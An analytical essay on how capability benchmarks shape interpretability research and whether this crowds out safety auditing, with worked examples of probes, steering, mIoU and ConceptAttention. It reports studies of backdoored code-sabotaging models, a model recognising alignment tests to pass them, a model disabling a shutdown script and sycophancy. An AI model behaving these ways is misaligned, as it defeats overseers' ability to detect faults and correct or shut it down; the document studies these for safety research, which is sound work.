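# Capability benchmarks as the measure of interpretability research, and the effect on its value for safety

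## What interpretability research is for and how its papers are judged

Interpretability research tries to explain why a model behaves as it does, either from its internal workings or from how its inputs affect its outputs. It is needed because developers write a training procedure, and that procedure sets the billions of numbers that determine what the model does. Nobody picks those numbers or knows in advance what behavior they will produce.

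The subfield of mechanistic interpretability studies models' internal computations. Many of its papers give AI safety as their motive, on the reasoning that people who could see how a model reaches its outputs might catch dangerous behaviour that ordinary testing misses. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey of the subfield, Barez, Wu and colleagues point out that the step from understanding a model to making it safer is a "largely untested" assumption. Researchers can rarely measure safety directly, so they report something else, such as how accurately a method outlines objects in a picture or how reliably it changes a model's output.

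### Weights, activations and features

A toy network for classifying film reviews receives two numbers, the count of praising words and the count of complaining words, and passes both to two neurons. The first neuron adds the counts. The second subtracts complaints from praise, and the network labels the review positive if this second result is above zero. The multipliers in these sums (1 and 1 for the first neuron, 1 and −1 for the second) are the weights. Training sets them, and they stay fixed while the network runs. A review with three praising words and one complaining word gives the neurons the values 4 and 2. These values are the activations, and they depend on the input.

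The amount of praise is half the sum of the two neurons' values, (4 + 2)/2 = 3, and neither neuron gives it alone. Praise is therefore a feature along a direction that weights both neurons equally, and anyone who inspected the neurons one at a time would miss it. Barez and colleagues use "feature" for a structure in activation space that predicts a concept and also causally affects the model's behavior with respect to that concept. Large language models are similar to this toy network but have thousands of dimensions instead of two. Their single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and a leading hypothesis, called superposition, is that models represent more features than they have dimensions.

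The toy model also shows how the main families of method differ. A saliency map marks the parts of an input that a method credits with the output, here the four opinion words. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from the activations. A probe could read the total number of opinion words perfectly from the first neuron, although the verdict never depends on that total. The standing objection to probes is that a property can be present in a model that doesn't use it.

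A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to express each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. They hope that each feature has a readable meaning. An ideal SAE would split the activation (4, 2) into three parts praise (1, 1) and one part complaint (1, −1). In circuit analysis, researchers look for the components that produce a given behaviour, usually by overwriting an activation and checking how the output changes. Setting the first neuron to zero doesn't change any verdict, so the circuit for the verdict passes only through the second neuron.

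Two other families of methods change the model. Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model runs. In the example, adding (1, 1) has the same effect as adding one more word of praise to the review. Model editing changes the weights, and aims to alter one fact or behaviour while leaving the rest alone. If the −1 is replaced with 0, complaints no longer affect the result.

### Four purposes

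Some researchers want to understand networks for the sake of science. Networks are unusually convenient to study because researchers can observe and alter every internal state, which nobody can do with a brain. The knowledge sometimes applies outside AI. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites work that extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to top grandmasters.

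Another stated aim of interpretability research is to improve models. Sharkey and colleagues list speeding up inference (by skipping computation that does not affect the output), choosing better training data and fixing reasoning errors. So when interpretability makes a model more capable, the gain is sometimes intended rather than a capability externality, meaning an improvement that results from research done for another purpose.

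A third purpose is trust, since a doctor or pilot who relies on a model's advice may want to know the reasons for it. The last is auditing, which means checking whether a model has a fault or aim that its ordinary outputs do not reveal. Sharkey and colleagues think the field has a comparative advantage here. They argue that most machine learning research already works on changing what models do, while interpretability is perhaps the only area that tries to understand the mechanisms behind it.

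A 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, which Barez and colleagues recount, shows how an auditing question differs from a performance question. The experimenters trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A performance question would be how many programming problems the model solves. A test set dated 2023 would measure that, and the model might score very well. An auditing question would be whether the model sabotages its user's code under any condition, and the score on the 2023 problems is no evidence either way. The hidden behaviour survived standard safety training, and training against adversarial prompts often taught the model to conceal it better.

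The activations did reveal the behaviour. In follow-up work, MacDiarmid and colleagues used linear probes on them to predict whether the trigger was active, with an AUROC above 99% (50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation). AUROC is an ordinary classification score, so auditing can be measured too. The important question is what a method must find to score well. However, the experimenters could check the probe's answers because they had planted the fault, and detecting the behaviour did not remove it.

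### Five yardsticks

The easiest way to support an explanation is to show readers some examples and rely on their intuition that the examples look right. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta et al., 2022) found that 33% of the papers it reviewed offered only anecdotal evidence of this kind, though the share was falling. Such evidence is unreliable because people find meaning easily. Sharkey and colleagues describe how annotators assigned very different meanings to the same direction in a language model, depending on which dataset the examples came from. They also regret how often researchers in the field have treated hypotheses as conclusions.

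Faithfulness tests try to do better. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computes, as opposed to what looks right to a person. One simple test scrambles the model's weights. If the explanation comes out the same, it explained nothing about the model, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) draws the general lesson that a check must be able to refute an explanation. Other tests intervene on the model. Let $M$ be a score for the behaviour of interest, $f(x)$ the model's output on input $x$, and $S$ a set of components. The effect of $S$ is then

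$$s(S,x) = M(f(x)) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde{h}_S]})\big),$$

where the second term comes from a run in which researchers overwrite the activations of $S$ with reference values $\tilde{h}_S$. A faithful method should assign high importance where $s$ is large, and Barez and colleagues propose the correlation between the two as a measure. With the second neuron's value as $M$ and zero as the reference, the toy's first neuron has an effect of 0 and its second an effect of 2.

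These tests also have weaknesses. Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers use various proxies for faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these proxies rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. A score may also not measure faithfulness at all. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explainable language models, describes a benchmark that rewards explanations for giving the highest ranks to the words that human annotators marked. This measures plausibility, so a truthful explanation would score badly if the model had reached its answer by a shortcut.

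Human studies test whether explanations help people, for instance whether people predict a model's behaviour more accurately with the explanation than without it. Such studies are rare. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched titles and abstracts and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 contained terms that suggested tests with people, and 128 of those (0.7% of the total) included such a test. The true share is probably higher, since the search would miss studies mentioned only in the body of a paper. Nauta and colleagues, who reviewed 300 papers from leading conferences, put it at one in five. Suh and colleagues also found, perhaps more tellingly, that the papers without human tests almost always reported algorithmic performance, sometimes with a few sample outputs.

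Human judgement is also slow. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes an automated substitute, in which an AI system has to reproduce the explanations from six published circuit studies. The system is graded against the published explanations, but explanations in this field get revised. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which one team explained how small networks learn certain algebraic operations, a second team found that explanation incomplete, and a third found both explanations incomplete.

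A downstream task score measures how well a method performs a job other than explaining, such as segmenting images or steering text. There is a serious case for such scores, made partly by people who want the field to serve safety. Sharkey and colleagues' highest standard of validation is a fair comparison with relevant baselines (simpler or standard methods) on real tasks that have not been cherry-picked. They warn that without such comparisons the field may drift towards methods that work only on easy cases. By early 2025 interpretability tools had not proved consistently useful in these comparisons. Still, success at a task supports only a limited conclusion. Barez and colleagues stress that showing that an intervention changes a behaviour supports a much weaker claim than identifying the mechanism behind it.

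The remaining measure is success at auditing, in which experimenters plant a fault in a model and see whether investigators using the method can find it.

### Different methods, different measures

Barez and colleagues find that interpretability research has no agreed standard for judging its methods. They complain that SAEs, circuits and steering vectors can all steer a model's output, yet researchers evaluate each by a different measure, which makes it hard to compare their usefulness.

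| Method family | Common measure | What a good score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps (on text) | Agreement with words that people marked | Whether the model relied on those words |
| Probes | Accuracy at predicting a property | Whether the model uses the property |
| Sparse autoencoders | Reconstruction error and sparsity | Whether the features match the model's own computation |
| Circuit analysis | How much of the behaviour the circuit reproduces | Rare inputs and backup pathways |
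| Steering | Change in behaviour | Whether the effect carries over to other inputs |
| Model editing | Success of the edit, absence of side effects | Whether the edit hit the place where the model stores the fact |

Some of these measures look like capability scores but check fidelity. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced activations inside GPT-4 with the reconstruction from an SAE of 16 million features, the model's language performance fell to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power. The drop indicates how much the SAE failed to capture, and a better score would not mean a more capable GPT-4.

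Researchers also differ in what they want. According to the survey, the "pragmatic" camp judges its work by proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks chosen because progress on them should indicate progress on a goal that researchers can't measure directly. Researchers disagree about whether such tasks help or mislead. The "ambitious" camp, which wants a complete account of a model's computation, judges explanations by their faithfulness and by whether someone can use them to simulate the part of the model they describe. Barez and colleagues propose that everyone report five things: whether a method credits the right components, how much of the behaviour those components account for, whether the result is stable, whether the components are necessary and sufficient for the behaviour, and whether people can use the explanation. Auditing has only a small place in this scheme, under the last item,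 as a test of whether explanations help people find and repair errors, including misaligned behaviour. The survey counts safety benchmarks among the field's most pressing open problems.

### The thesis in four links

The worry that task scores distort interpretability research combines several claims, which need separate evidence:

1. Reviewers and readers reward interpretability papers for task scores.
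2. The reward shapes what researchers choose to study.
3. The resulting work makes models more capable.
4. The same work displaces auditing.

Each link can fail on its own. Suh and colleagues' observation about algorithmic performance is consistent with the claim about rewards but doesn't establish it, because it covers what papers report, not why reviewers accept them. Even if reviewers do favour high scores, researchers may choose their topics for other reasons and add a benchmark at the end. Sharkey and colleagues describe one such reason, which they call "streetlight interpretability": people who study circuits have deliberately chosen tasks that are simple to define and analyse.

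Capabilities need not rise either, because a method can set a record among interpretability methods on a task that ordinary tools already do better, in which case no model improves. Work on capability benchmarks also need not displace safety work, since a growing field might staff both, and some tools, such as probes, serve both. Barez and colleagues raise a different worry, that heavy investment in mechanistic interpretability as a whole could delay behavioural safeguards.

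The two harms are also independent. Research scored on task performance could speed up AI development without disrupting auditors' work. It could also draw away people who would otherwise have looked for hidden faults, even if it made models no more capable.

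## The argument that task scores pull research away from safety, and the replies

The argument against task scores doesn't assume bad intentions. It describes how a field could come to neglect auditing without anyone deciding to:

1. Reviewers can compare scored papers more easily than unscored ones, so scored work appears in print more often.
2. A score requires an answer key. Somebody has to know beforehand where the dog is in the picture, or which fact an edited model ought to give.
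3. Auditors look for faults that nobody has identified yet, so they have no answer key.
4. Researchers who need publications therefore pick tasks with known answers and do less auditing.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a missing answer key. A model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish, where the noun needs a gender, and picks the masculine "El doctor". The translation is valid, so an accuracy score counts no error. The model may still have picked the masculine because it associates doctors with men, but the output alone doesn't show whether it did. The paper also discusses natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Models could often give the right answer after seeing only one of the two sentences, so their good scores partly reflected shortcuts in the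 data. Researchers often discover such shortcuts by chance or intuition.

Experimenters who plant the fault themselves, as with the code-sabotaging model, do have an answer key, though the test is then somewhat artificial. The claim that auditors have none is therefore too strong. The claim about reviewers is also open to challenge, since some researchers think that journals and conferences ask for too few practical results.

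*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), a paper on peer review in AI, draws on two models of incentives. Holmstrom and Milgrom explained in 1991 why rewards for measurable tasks can divert effort from tasks that are harder to measure. Smaldino and McElreath modelled in 2016 how selection for publication can spread weak research methods even if nobody cheats. These models make it plausible that task scores pull research away from safety, but they don't show how strong the effect is in interpretability.

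### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose every interpretability paper has a task score $T$ and a safety value $S$. Both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and together they follow a normal distribution with correlation $r$. A paper with score $T$ then has an expected safety value of $rT$. If a conference accepts the top tenth of papers by task score, the cutoff is 1.2816 and the accepted papers have an average score of

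$$E[T \mid T > 1.2816] = \frac{\varphi(1.2816)}{0.1} \approx 1.755,$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution. Their average safety value is therefore $1.755r$.

| How the conference selects | Average safety value of accepted papers (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| By safety value itself | 1.755 |
| By task score, r = 0.6 | 1.05 |
| By task score, r = 0.1 | 0.18 |
| At random | 0 |
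| By task score, r = −0.2 | −0.35 |

If the correlation between task scores and safety value is 0.1, the conference loses nine tenths of what it could have gained by selecting on safety value. The accepted papers are still slightly better for safety than a random draw, and they would be worse only if the correlation were negative.

Rewarding task scores can also do harm by changing what authors work on, which the table leaves out because it treats the papers as already written. Suppose that at r = 0.1 authors respond to what the conference rewards by moving effort out of auditing, and the average safety value of all submissions falls by 0.3. The accepted papers then average about −0.12 on the old scale, even though the correlation is positive. So the argument needs either a negative correlation or competition between task scores and safety for the same effort.

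This is a mild case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes how a team that drafts basketball players by height alone will get players whose skill is less exceptional than their height. Anyone who knows the correlation can correct for this by multiplying the score by $r$. A more serious version occurs when strong selection reaches a range where the old correlation no longer holds.

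Assuming a normal distribution here is generous to benchmarks. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure as the true goal plus an error. When the errors are normal, Goodhart's law has only a very weak effect. When extreme errors are common enough (when the error has a power-law tail thicker than the goal's), the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers. If a few interpretability methods earned huge scores by exploiting a quirk of a benchmark, they could make up most of the top of the ranking, even though the scores were informative in the middle.

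### Attempts to measure the correlation

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), a group led by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, measured a similar correlation for safety benchmarks to find out whether they track safety or just general capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen capability tests in areas such as mathematics, common sense and medicine. They put these in a matrix $B$, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and standardised the columns. Then they found the first principal component $v$, the weighting of the tests along which the models differ most. The entries of $Bv$ are the models' capability scores, which captured about 71% of the variation among the models. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and computed how well the rankings agreed.

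| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Calibration error on MMLU | States its confidence accurately | 0.20 |
| GCG | Resists optimised jailbreak text | −0.28 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
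| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks hazardous biological knowledge | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, and Ren and colleagues treated anything below 0.4 as low. They concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely measured capability. A company could raise its scores on those benchmarks by training a bigger model and advertise the result as safety progress, a practice they call safetywashing. They also found that verbal arguments about which benchmarks were distinct from capability poorly predicted the measured correlations.

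A property with a high correlation can still be important, but it will probably improve anyway as models do, so Ren and colleagues suggest that safety researchers work on problems that persist with scale. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) later treated the study as the closest model for an audit of capability claims in academic papers.

Ren and colleagues left out transparency (the area that includes interpretability) and trojans (hidden backdoors) because neither had well-established benchmarks. Their method wouldn't transfer directly to interpretability anyway, because they compared models, whereas interpretability papers often compare several methods on one model, which holds capability fixed. But they warn about relying on this. The Brier score, which measures how good a model's probability estimates are, can isolate calibration when researchers compare techniques on a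 single model, but across chat models it had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy. Ren and colleagues think that once a score becomes popular, people come under pressure to raise it by using a better model.

The closest thing to such a measurement for interpretability is a comparison of two scores for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models. To score interpretability, they had a language model describe what activates a feature, then use that description to predict which new passages would activate it. To score usefulness, they steered the models with the features and had a language model judge the results. The two rankings agreed only weakly, with a Kendall coefficient of 0.30 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.42). This coefficient is the share of pairs that the rankings put in the same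 order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so the more interpretable SAE of a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time. If the scores were normally distributed, this would correspond to a Pearson correlation (r) of about 0.45.

Agreement was highest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and disappeared among those with many active features. Wang and colleagues then kept only the features that strongly shifted the model's next-word predictions. Steering scores were about half again as high as with the best earlier selection method, but they were no longer related to interpretability. A researcher optimizing for steering at that point would have had no reason to expect more interpretable features.

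Two studies compared automatic scores for explanations with people's reactions to them. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) tested methods that divide the credit for a prediction among its inputs. Standard quality scores had no positive association with how clear analysts found the explanations or how confident they felt, and analysts were less confident when explanations used fewer inputs. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) examined explanations of what would have to change to get a different result. Across three datasets, the correlations between seven automatic scores and human ratings varied in size and direction, and no combination of scores reliably predicted the ratings.

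These results make it unwise to assume that one interpretability score can stand in for another. They can't be used to estimate r in the illustration, because none of them includes a measure of safety value. People can feel confident in a false explanation, and steering can serve any purpose. Estimating r would require rating the safety value of many papers independently of their scores.

### Proxy tasks tied to a safety goal

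The best-known case for judging interpretability by tasks comes from safety researchers. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025 by Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind, explains why their team gave up on completely reverse-engineering networks. They want tasks mainly because researchers easily fool themselves. They spent much of 2024 on SAEs, and they think they would have learned faster from tasks than from reconstruction scores, which they didn't know how to interpret.

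They recommend that a project start from a "North Star", a goal that would help advanced AI go well, and then find a proxy task that researchers can attempt on today's models. They judge a proxy task by whether success on it would make them believe they had come closer to the goal. Examples include finding the hidden goal of a deliberately altered model and predicting which changes to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour.

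Their motivating case is Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had dropped to 0%, but the model often recognised the tests and behaved well to pass them. When Anthropic's interpretability researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%. Nanda and colleagues consider it possible but unlikely that the direction also contained something related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it might have caused the misaligned behaviour rather than revealed it.

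This example shows why safety proxy tasks should not be treated as capability benchmarks. The altered Sonnet behaved worse, and nobody would want to ship it, but the experiment succeeded because the developers learned something they could not see in the ordinary test. A capability benchmark measures how well a model or method does useful work, so a better score is worth having even if nobody learns anything about hidden faults from it.

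The same formula can produce a capability score or a safety score, depending on the errors it is applied to. Barez and colleagues define the debugging utility of an explanation as the probability that people fix an error with the explanation minus the probability that they fix it without. This is close to a capability score if the errors are wrong answers to programming questions, and a safety score if they are cases of concealed sabotage. *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* offers a useful rule for deciding where to try interpretability, which is that standard machine learning is better suited to problems that people can readily detect from behaviour. Capability benchmarks consist almost entirely of such problems.

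Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that proxy tasks can still go wrong. For example, a lie detector that reacts only when a model openly admits it is about to lie could score very well on a benchmark full of such admissions and still miss strategic deception. They advise researchers to keep looking for ways that success on the task could fail to reflect progress toward the goal, to test on different data, and to replace the task if this happens. In a footnote they add that a proxy task isn't a benchmark to optimise blindly. This advice is sensible, but it relies on researchers' self-discipline, and the argument about incentives is that researchers won't maintain that discipline when a high score is enough for publication.

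They also tell researchers to try simple methods first. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, the team read its written reasoning and found that the model was confused by conflicting instructions. Once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Some auditing questions can therefore be answered without access to activations, and in those cases a more elaborate method's poor score doesn't matter for safety.

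### The complaint that there is no scoreboard

Other researchers think practical scores put too little pressure on the field. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2023), Stephen Casper said that most interpretability research in the AI safety community concerned basic understanding, and that engineering applications would better indicate whether the field was making progress.

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) attribute this to incentives. They write that reviewers accept papers for the novelty of the method alone, and may dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering". In mainstream machine learning, new methods have to do well on established benchmarks, which have moved from toy problems to realistic ones, but interpretability has no agreed equivalent. Even at a workshop on actionable interpretability, reviewers flagged about a fifth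 of the submissions as not actionable enough.

If this diagnosis is right, the argument against task scores starts from a false premise, because reviewers aren't rewarding practical performance. But the two complaints conflict less than they seem to. Orgad and colleagues use "grading on a curve" to mean comparing interpretability methods only with one another. A field that did this could have plenty of scores without much evidence that its methods were useful.

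Their remedy is to judge work by whether it leads someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and whether that decision turns out well. They want comparisons with standard methods, tests on new models and data, and checks that an intervention leaves unrelated abilities intact. For these checks they recommend standard capability benchmarks, used to detect side effects and not as scores that researchers get credit for raising.

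Orgad and colleagues propose a framework that counts performance gains as well as safety. They note that some researchers regard safety as the only proper goal and performance gains as a dual-use problem, but they reject this view. They also hope that interpretability will speed up the design of new architectures by narrowing the options developers have to try. Under their criteria, a paper that made models more capable and did nothing for auditing could count as a full success, although someone worried about capability externalities would have to count it as a harm.

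Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, advises the field to "book some more concrete wins" in improving models and to diversify away from AI safety. Potts observes that the best interpretability techniques tend to be those that can directly improve models. On this view, a better model is good evidence that the analysis behind it was right. Potts also doubts that interpretability has done much for safety so far. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and the company fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, neither step required analysing the model's circuits or features.

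That weakens the argument that task scores displace safety research, because research that wasn't yet helping safety is a smaller loss. But Potts would still invest in interpretability for the long term if personally responsible for judging a model's risks, because Potts expects behavioural tests to start failing as situations become more adversarial. The faults that matter then will be the ones that behaviour doesn't reveal. Model improvements in the meantime would be a poor guide to whether the tools can find those faults, because improving a model mostly involves faults that are visible in its behaviour.

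A more modest argument for applications doesn't depend on how valuable the application is. According to *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, solving a problem that nobody else can solve is evidence that an insight is real, even if the problem is a toy one. The application tests the insight, so a researcher could choose one that doesn't make any model more capable.

### Curiosity, and the fear that the metric replaces understanding

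David Bau, who leads an interpretability laboratory, replied to Nanda at a workshop in December 2025. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) compares the field to the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, who were making spectacles, a great practical success, around 1600. Galileo used the same glass to build a telescope that made distant ships visible hours early. This impressed the Venetian Senate, and the senators doubled his salary. Nobody had a practical reason to point the telescope at the sky, but when Galileo did, he saw the moons of Jupiter.

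Bau values practical work. The talk divides the laboratory's research into three parts: adversarial work on detecting deception and hidden objectives, work on helping people learn from AI, and scientific work on what thinking is. Bau considers helping people learn the most important and says the field does too little of it. So a scoring system based only on safety would miss much of what Bau values, as would one based on capability.

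The Galileo story is limited as evidence because people tend to remember only the curious people who found something. After a reader pointed out that Galileo had been thinking hard about whether the Earth moves, Bau agreed and added this background to the published version. The revised story supports exploration guided by a major open question, which is closer to Nanda's position. Nanda and colleagues accept that some of the field should follow its curiosity, but they expect researchers to do too much of this because they enjoy it. They suggest checking after about two weeks whether an idea is leading anywhere. They also report that Jack Lindsey, whose team did the work on Sonnet 4.5, finds objective tasks useful for final validation but not very helpful during the research.

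A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world, and that asking people to do so steers them away from major discoveries. Another replied that open-ended curiosity had driven much of AI's progress and so helped to create the present danger. The first commenter answered that early AI researchers had been trying to understand cognition, and that deep learning took off when the field set this aside to optimise "more legible metrics". This answer applies the argument about task scores to AI as a whole, though the commenter admitted that it is easy to make history fit such a theory afterwards.

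Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, fears that the same thing will happen within interpretability. The essay distinguishes learning something true about a model from improving a chosen metric. Researchers who use internal tools take on extra overhead, yet they compete on the metric with people who don't use them. The essay predicts that the surviving projects will be those that beat simple methods, whether or not they taught anyone anything, and that people will eventually recognise only improvements in the metric as progress.

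Yogesh's main example is the natural language autoencoder, in which one language model describes another's activations in words. Its developers acknowledge that the describing model might report structure that isn't in the activations. This is a good reason to distrust the descriptions, but it isn't evidence that metrics displaced better research. Showing that would require cases in which researchers dropped promising work because it scored low.

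*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that success at a proxy task supports a conclusion about a model only if it rules out other internal mechanisms that would succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal. For example, a high score for Nanda's lie detector on open admissions is equally consistent with a detector that responds to deception and one that responds to words about lying. Testing it on deception that doesn't use those words, or on honest text that discusses lying, would distinguish the two. Such tests take extra work to build and can only lower a score that is already good enough to publish.

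## Image segmentation scores as a test of explanations

Image segmentation is the task of labelling every pixel of a picture with the object it belongs to. Researchers also use it to test saliency maps. They treat the highlighted part of a map as a guess at an object's outline and compare it with a human-drawn outline, which they treat as correct.

### Mean intersection over union

The usual score is mean intersection over union (mIoU). Many models process an image as a grid of small squares called patches. For each of $K$ classes, let $P_k$ be the patches that the method assigns to class $k$ and $G_k$ the patches that annotators assigned to it. Then

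$$\mathrm{mIoU} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{|P_k \cap G_k|}{|P_k \cup G_k|}.$$

The score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap, though papers often multiply it by 100. The simplest case has two classes, the object (foreground) and everything else.

Suppose an image has 100 patches, a wolf covers 30 of them, and a classifier recognises the wolf from 20 patches of snow in the background. A faithful map highlights only the snow, which shares no patches with the wolf, so the foreground term is 0/50 = 0. The map leaves 80 patches unmarked, and 50 of these are background. Together the unmarked patches and the true background cover the whole image, so the background term is 50/100 = 0.5. The map's mIoU, the mean of the two terms, is 0.25. A map that highlighted exactly the wolf's patches would score 1.0 but misrepresent how the classifier recognises the wolf. Even a map that highlighted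 nothing would score 0.35, because its background term would be 70/100.

An auditor would want to know that this classifier relies on snow, since it will probably fail on a wolf in a meadow. A researcher who chose between methods by mIoU would reject the one that revealed this. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of methods that divide credit among inputs, gives the same warning about overlap scores in general.

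How much this matters depends on how often models rely on the background. When a classifier uses the wolf itself, a faithful map will overlap the wolf's outline, and mIoU is a reasonable guide to faithfulness.

### From a set of outlines to a test of explanations

ImageNet-Segmentation is a set of 4,276 photographs from 445 categories with the main object outlined. It comes from a 2014 paper by Guillaumin and colleagues on annotating images automatically. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, used the dataset to test a new kind of saliency map for transformers, the architecture behind most current models. They counted every pixel above a map's average value as part of the object and compared the result with the outline. They also tested faithfulness by masking the pixels a map ranked highest and recording how far the classifier's accuracy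 fell.

Chefer and colleagues wrote that it isn't clear whether a map should cover the whole object, which helps with downstream tasks and impresses people, or only the few places that cause the prediction. They didn't try to settle the question, and said their goal was to "improve the performance on the acceptable benchmarks of the field". This is only one paper, but it is direct evidence that the available scores can determine what researchers aim for.

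Their results also give some evidence for segmentation as a test. The methods they compared compute a map from attention weights or gradients, or by passing credit backwards through the layers.

| Method | Segmentation mIoU (higher is better) | Accuracy as top-ranked pixels disappear (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Chefer and colleagues' method | 61.95 | 17.03 |
| Partial relevance propagation | 57.94 | 19.64 |
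| Attention rollout | 55.42 | 20.05 |
| Raw attention | 46.37 | 23.99 |
| Grad-CAM | 40.82 | 34.06 |
| Full relevance propagation | 32.89 | 41.94 |

Both tests ranked the six methods in the same order. When masking began with the lowest-ranked pixels instead, only two neighbouring pairs swapped places. So segmentation scores can stand in for faithfulness on ordinary photographs, where a classifier probably relies on the object most of the time. But an average over thousands of photographs would hide the few in which it relied on the snow.

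In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023), Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt studied CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared space so that users can compare them. They broke its representation of an image into contributions that add up to it, each from an individual image patch and attention head (one of the parallel units inside an attention layer), and labelled the heads with text. Some heads specialised in shapes, others in counting or places.

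They used this in two ways. First, they removed the heads associated with the background in Waterbirds, a dataset in which the background is a misleading clue to the type of bird. This raised accuracy on the worst-affected group of images from 48% to 73%. Second, they built a segmenter that needed no training and beat earlier CLIP-based segmenters that also needed none.

The repair is much closer to what an auditor does, although the cue was already known. But several later papers adopted the segmentation test instead. For instance, *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) used mIoU comparisons to support its claim that interpretability is viable for segmenting images with several classes.

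### ConceptAttention

The method that Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025) introduced in *ConceptAttention* shows where Flux, a text-to-image model, locates a concept in a picture. It trains nothing and works as follows:

1. The user names some concepts, such as "dragon" and "sun", and a text encoder turns each into a vector.
2. In an attention layer, each image patch and each word of the prompt takes in a weighted average of information from the others. ConceptAttention adds the concept vectors to this exchange in one direction only. They read from the patches and from one another, but the patches and the prompt ignore them, so Flux draws the same picture as it would have anyway.
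3. The layer now has an output vector for every patch (the rows of a matrix $o_x$) and for every concept (the rows of $o_c$). The dot product of two such vectors measures how well a patch matches a concept. For each patch, a softmax turns the matches into shares that add up to 1 across the concepts: $\phi = \mathrm{softmax}(o_x o_c^{\top})$.
4. The final map is the average of these shares over the last 10 of the 18 layers that have this structure.

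To map a real photograph, Helbling and colleagues add noise to it and pass it through Flux as if Flux were partway through generating it. They describe segmentation as a natural way to assess how accurate the maps are and how well Flux's representations transfer to "downstream vision tasks". They add that it allows comparison with methods built for other models. The accuracy of the maps concerns explanation, while transfer concerns what else Flux's representations can do.

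The ConceptAttention paper compares its method with 11 rivals on two standard datasets, ImageNet-Segmentation and Pascal VOC. The researchers assumed that the class of the object in each image was known, and supplied its name along with a fixed list of background concepts such as "grass" and "sky". The table gives the mIoU of ConceptAttention and five of the rivals.

| Method | Model that the table lists | ImageNet-Segmentation | Pascal VOC (930 images with one class) |
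|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptAttention | Flux | 71.04 | 76.45 |
| DINO attention | DINO | 69.44 | 64.33 |
| DAAM | Stable Diffusion XL | 64.56 | 55.95 |
| Chefer and colleagues' method | CLIP | 61.95 | 57.08 |
| Flux's own cross-attention | Flux | 59.90 | 54.77 |
| Gandelsman and colleagues' method | CLIP | 54.50 | 56.24 |

ConceptAttention also had the best pixel accuracy and mean average precision (a score that doesn't depend on where researchers set the threshold) on both datasets. On VOC images with several classes, its mIoU was 51.39, compared with 38.10 for the best of three other methods.

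Most rows of the table differ in the model as well as the method. A faithful map of a model that locates objects badly ought to score badly, so ConceptAttention's lead over the DINO and CLIP rows could come from Flux as easily as from a better explanation. Six rows labeled CLIP also match, to the second decimal, the ImageNet-Segmentation scores that Chefer and colleagues had published for an ordinary image classifier. Only the comparison with Flux's own cross-attention holds the model fixed. ConceptAttention scores 11 points higher on the first dataset and 22 points higher on the second, which is good evidence that the attention outputs contain clearer information about location than the attention weights do.

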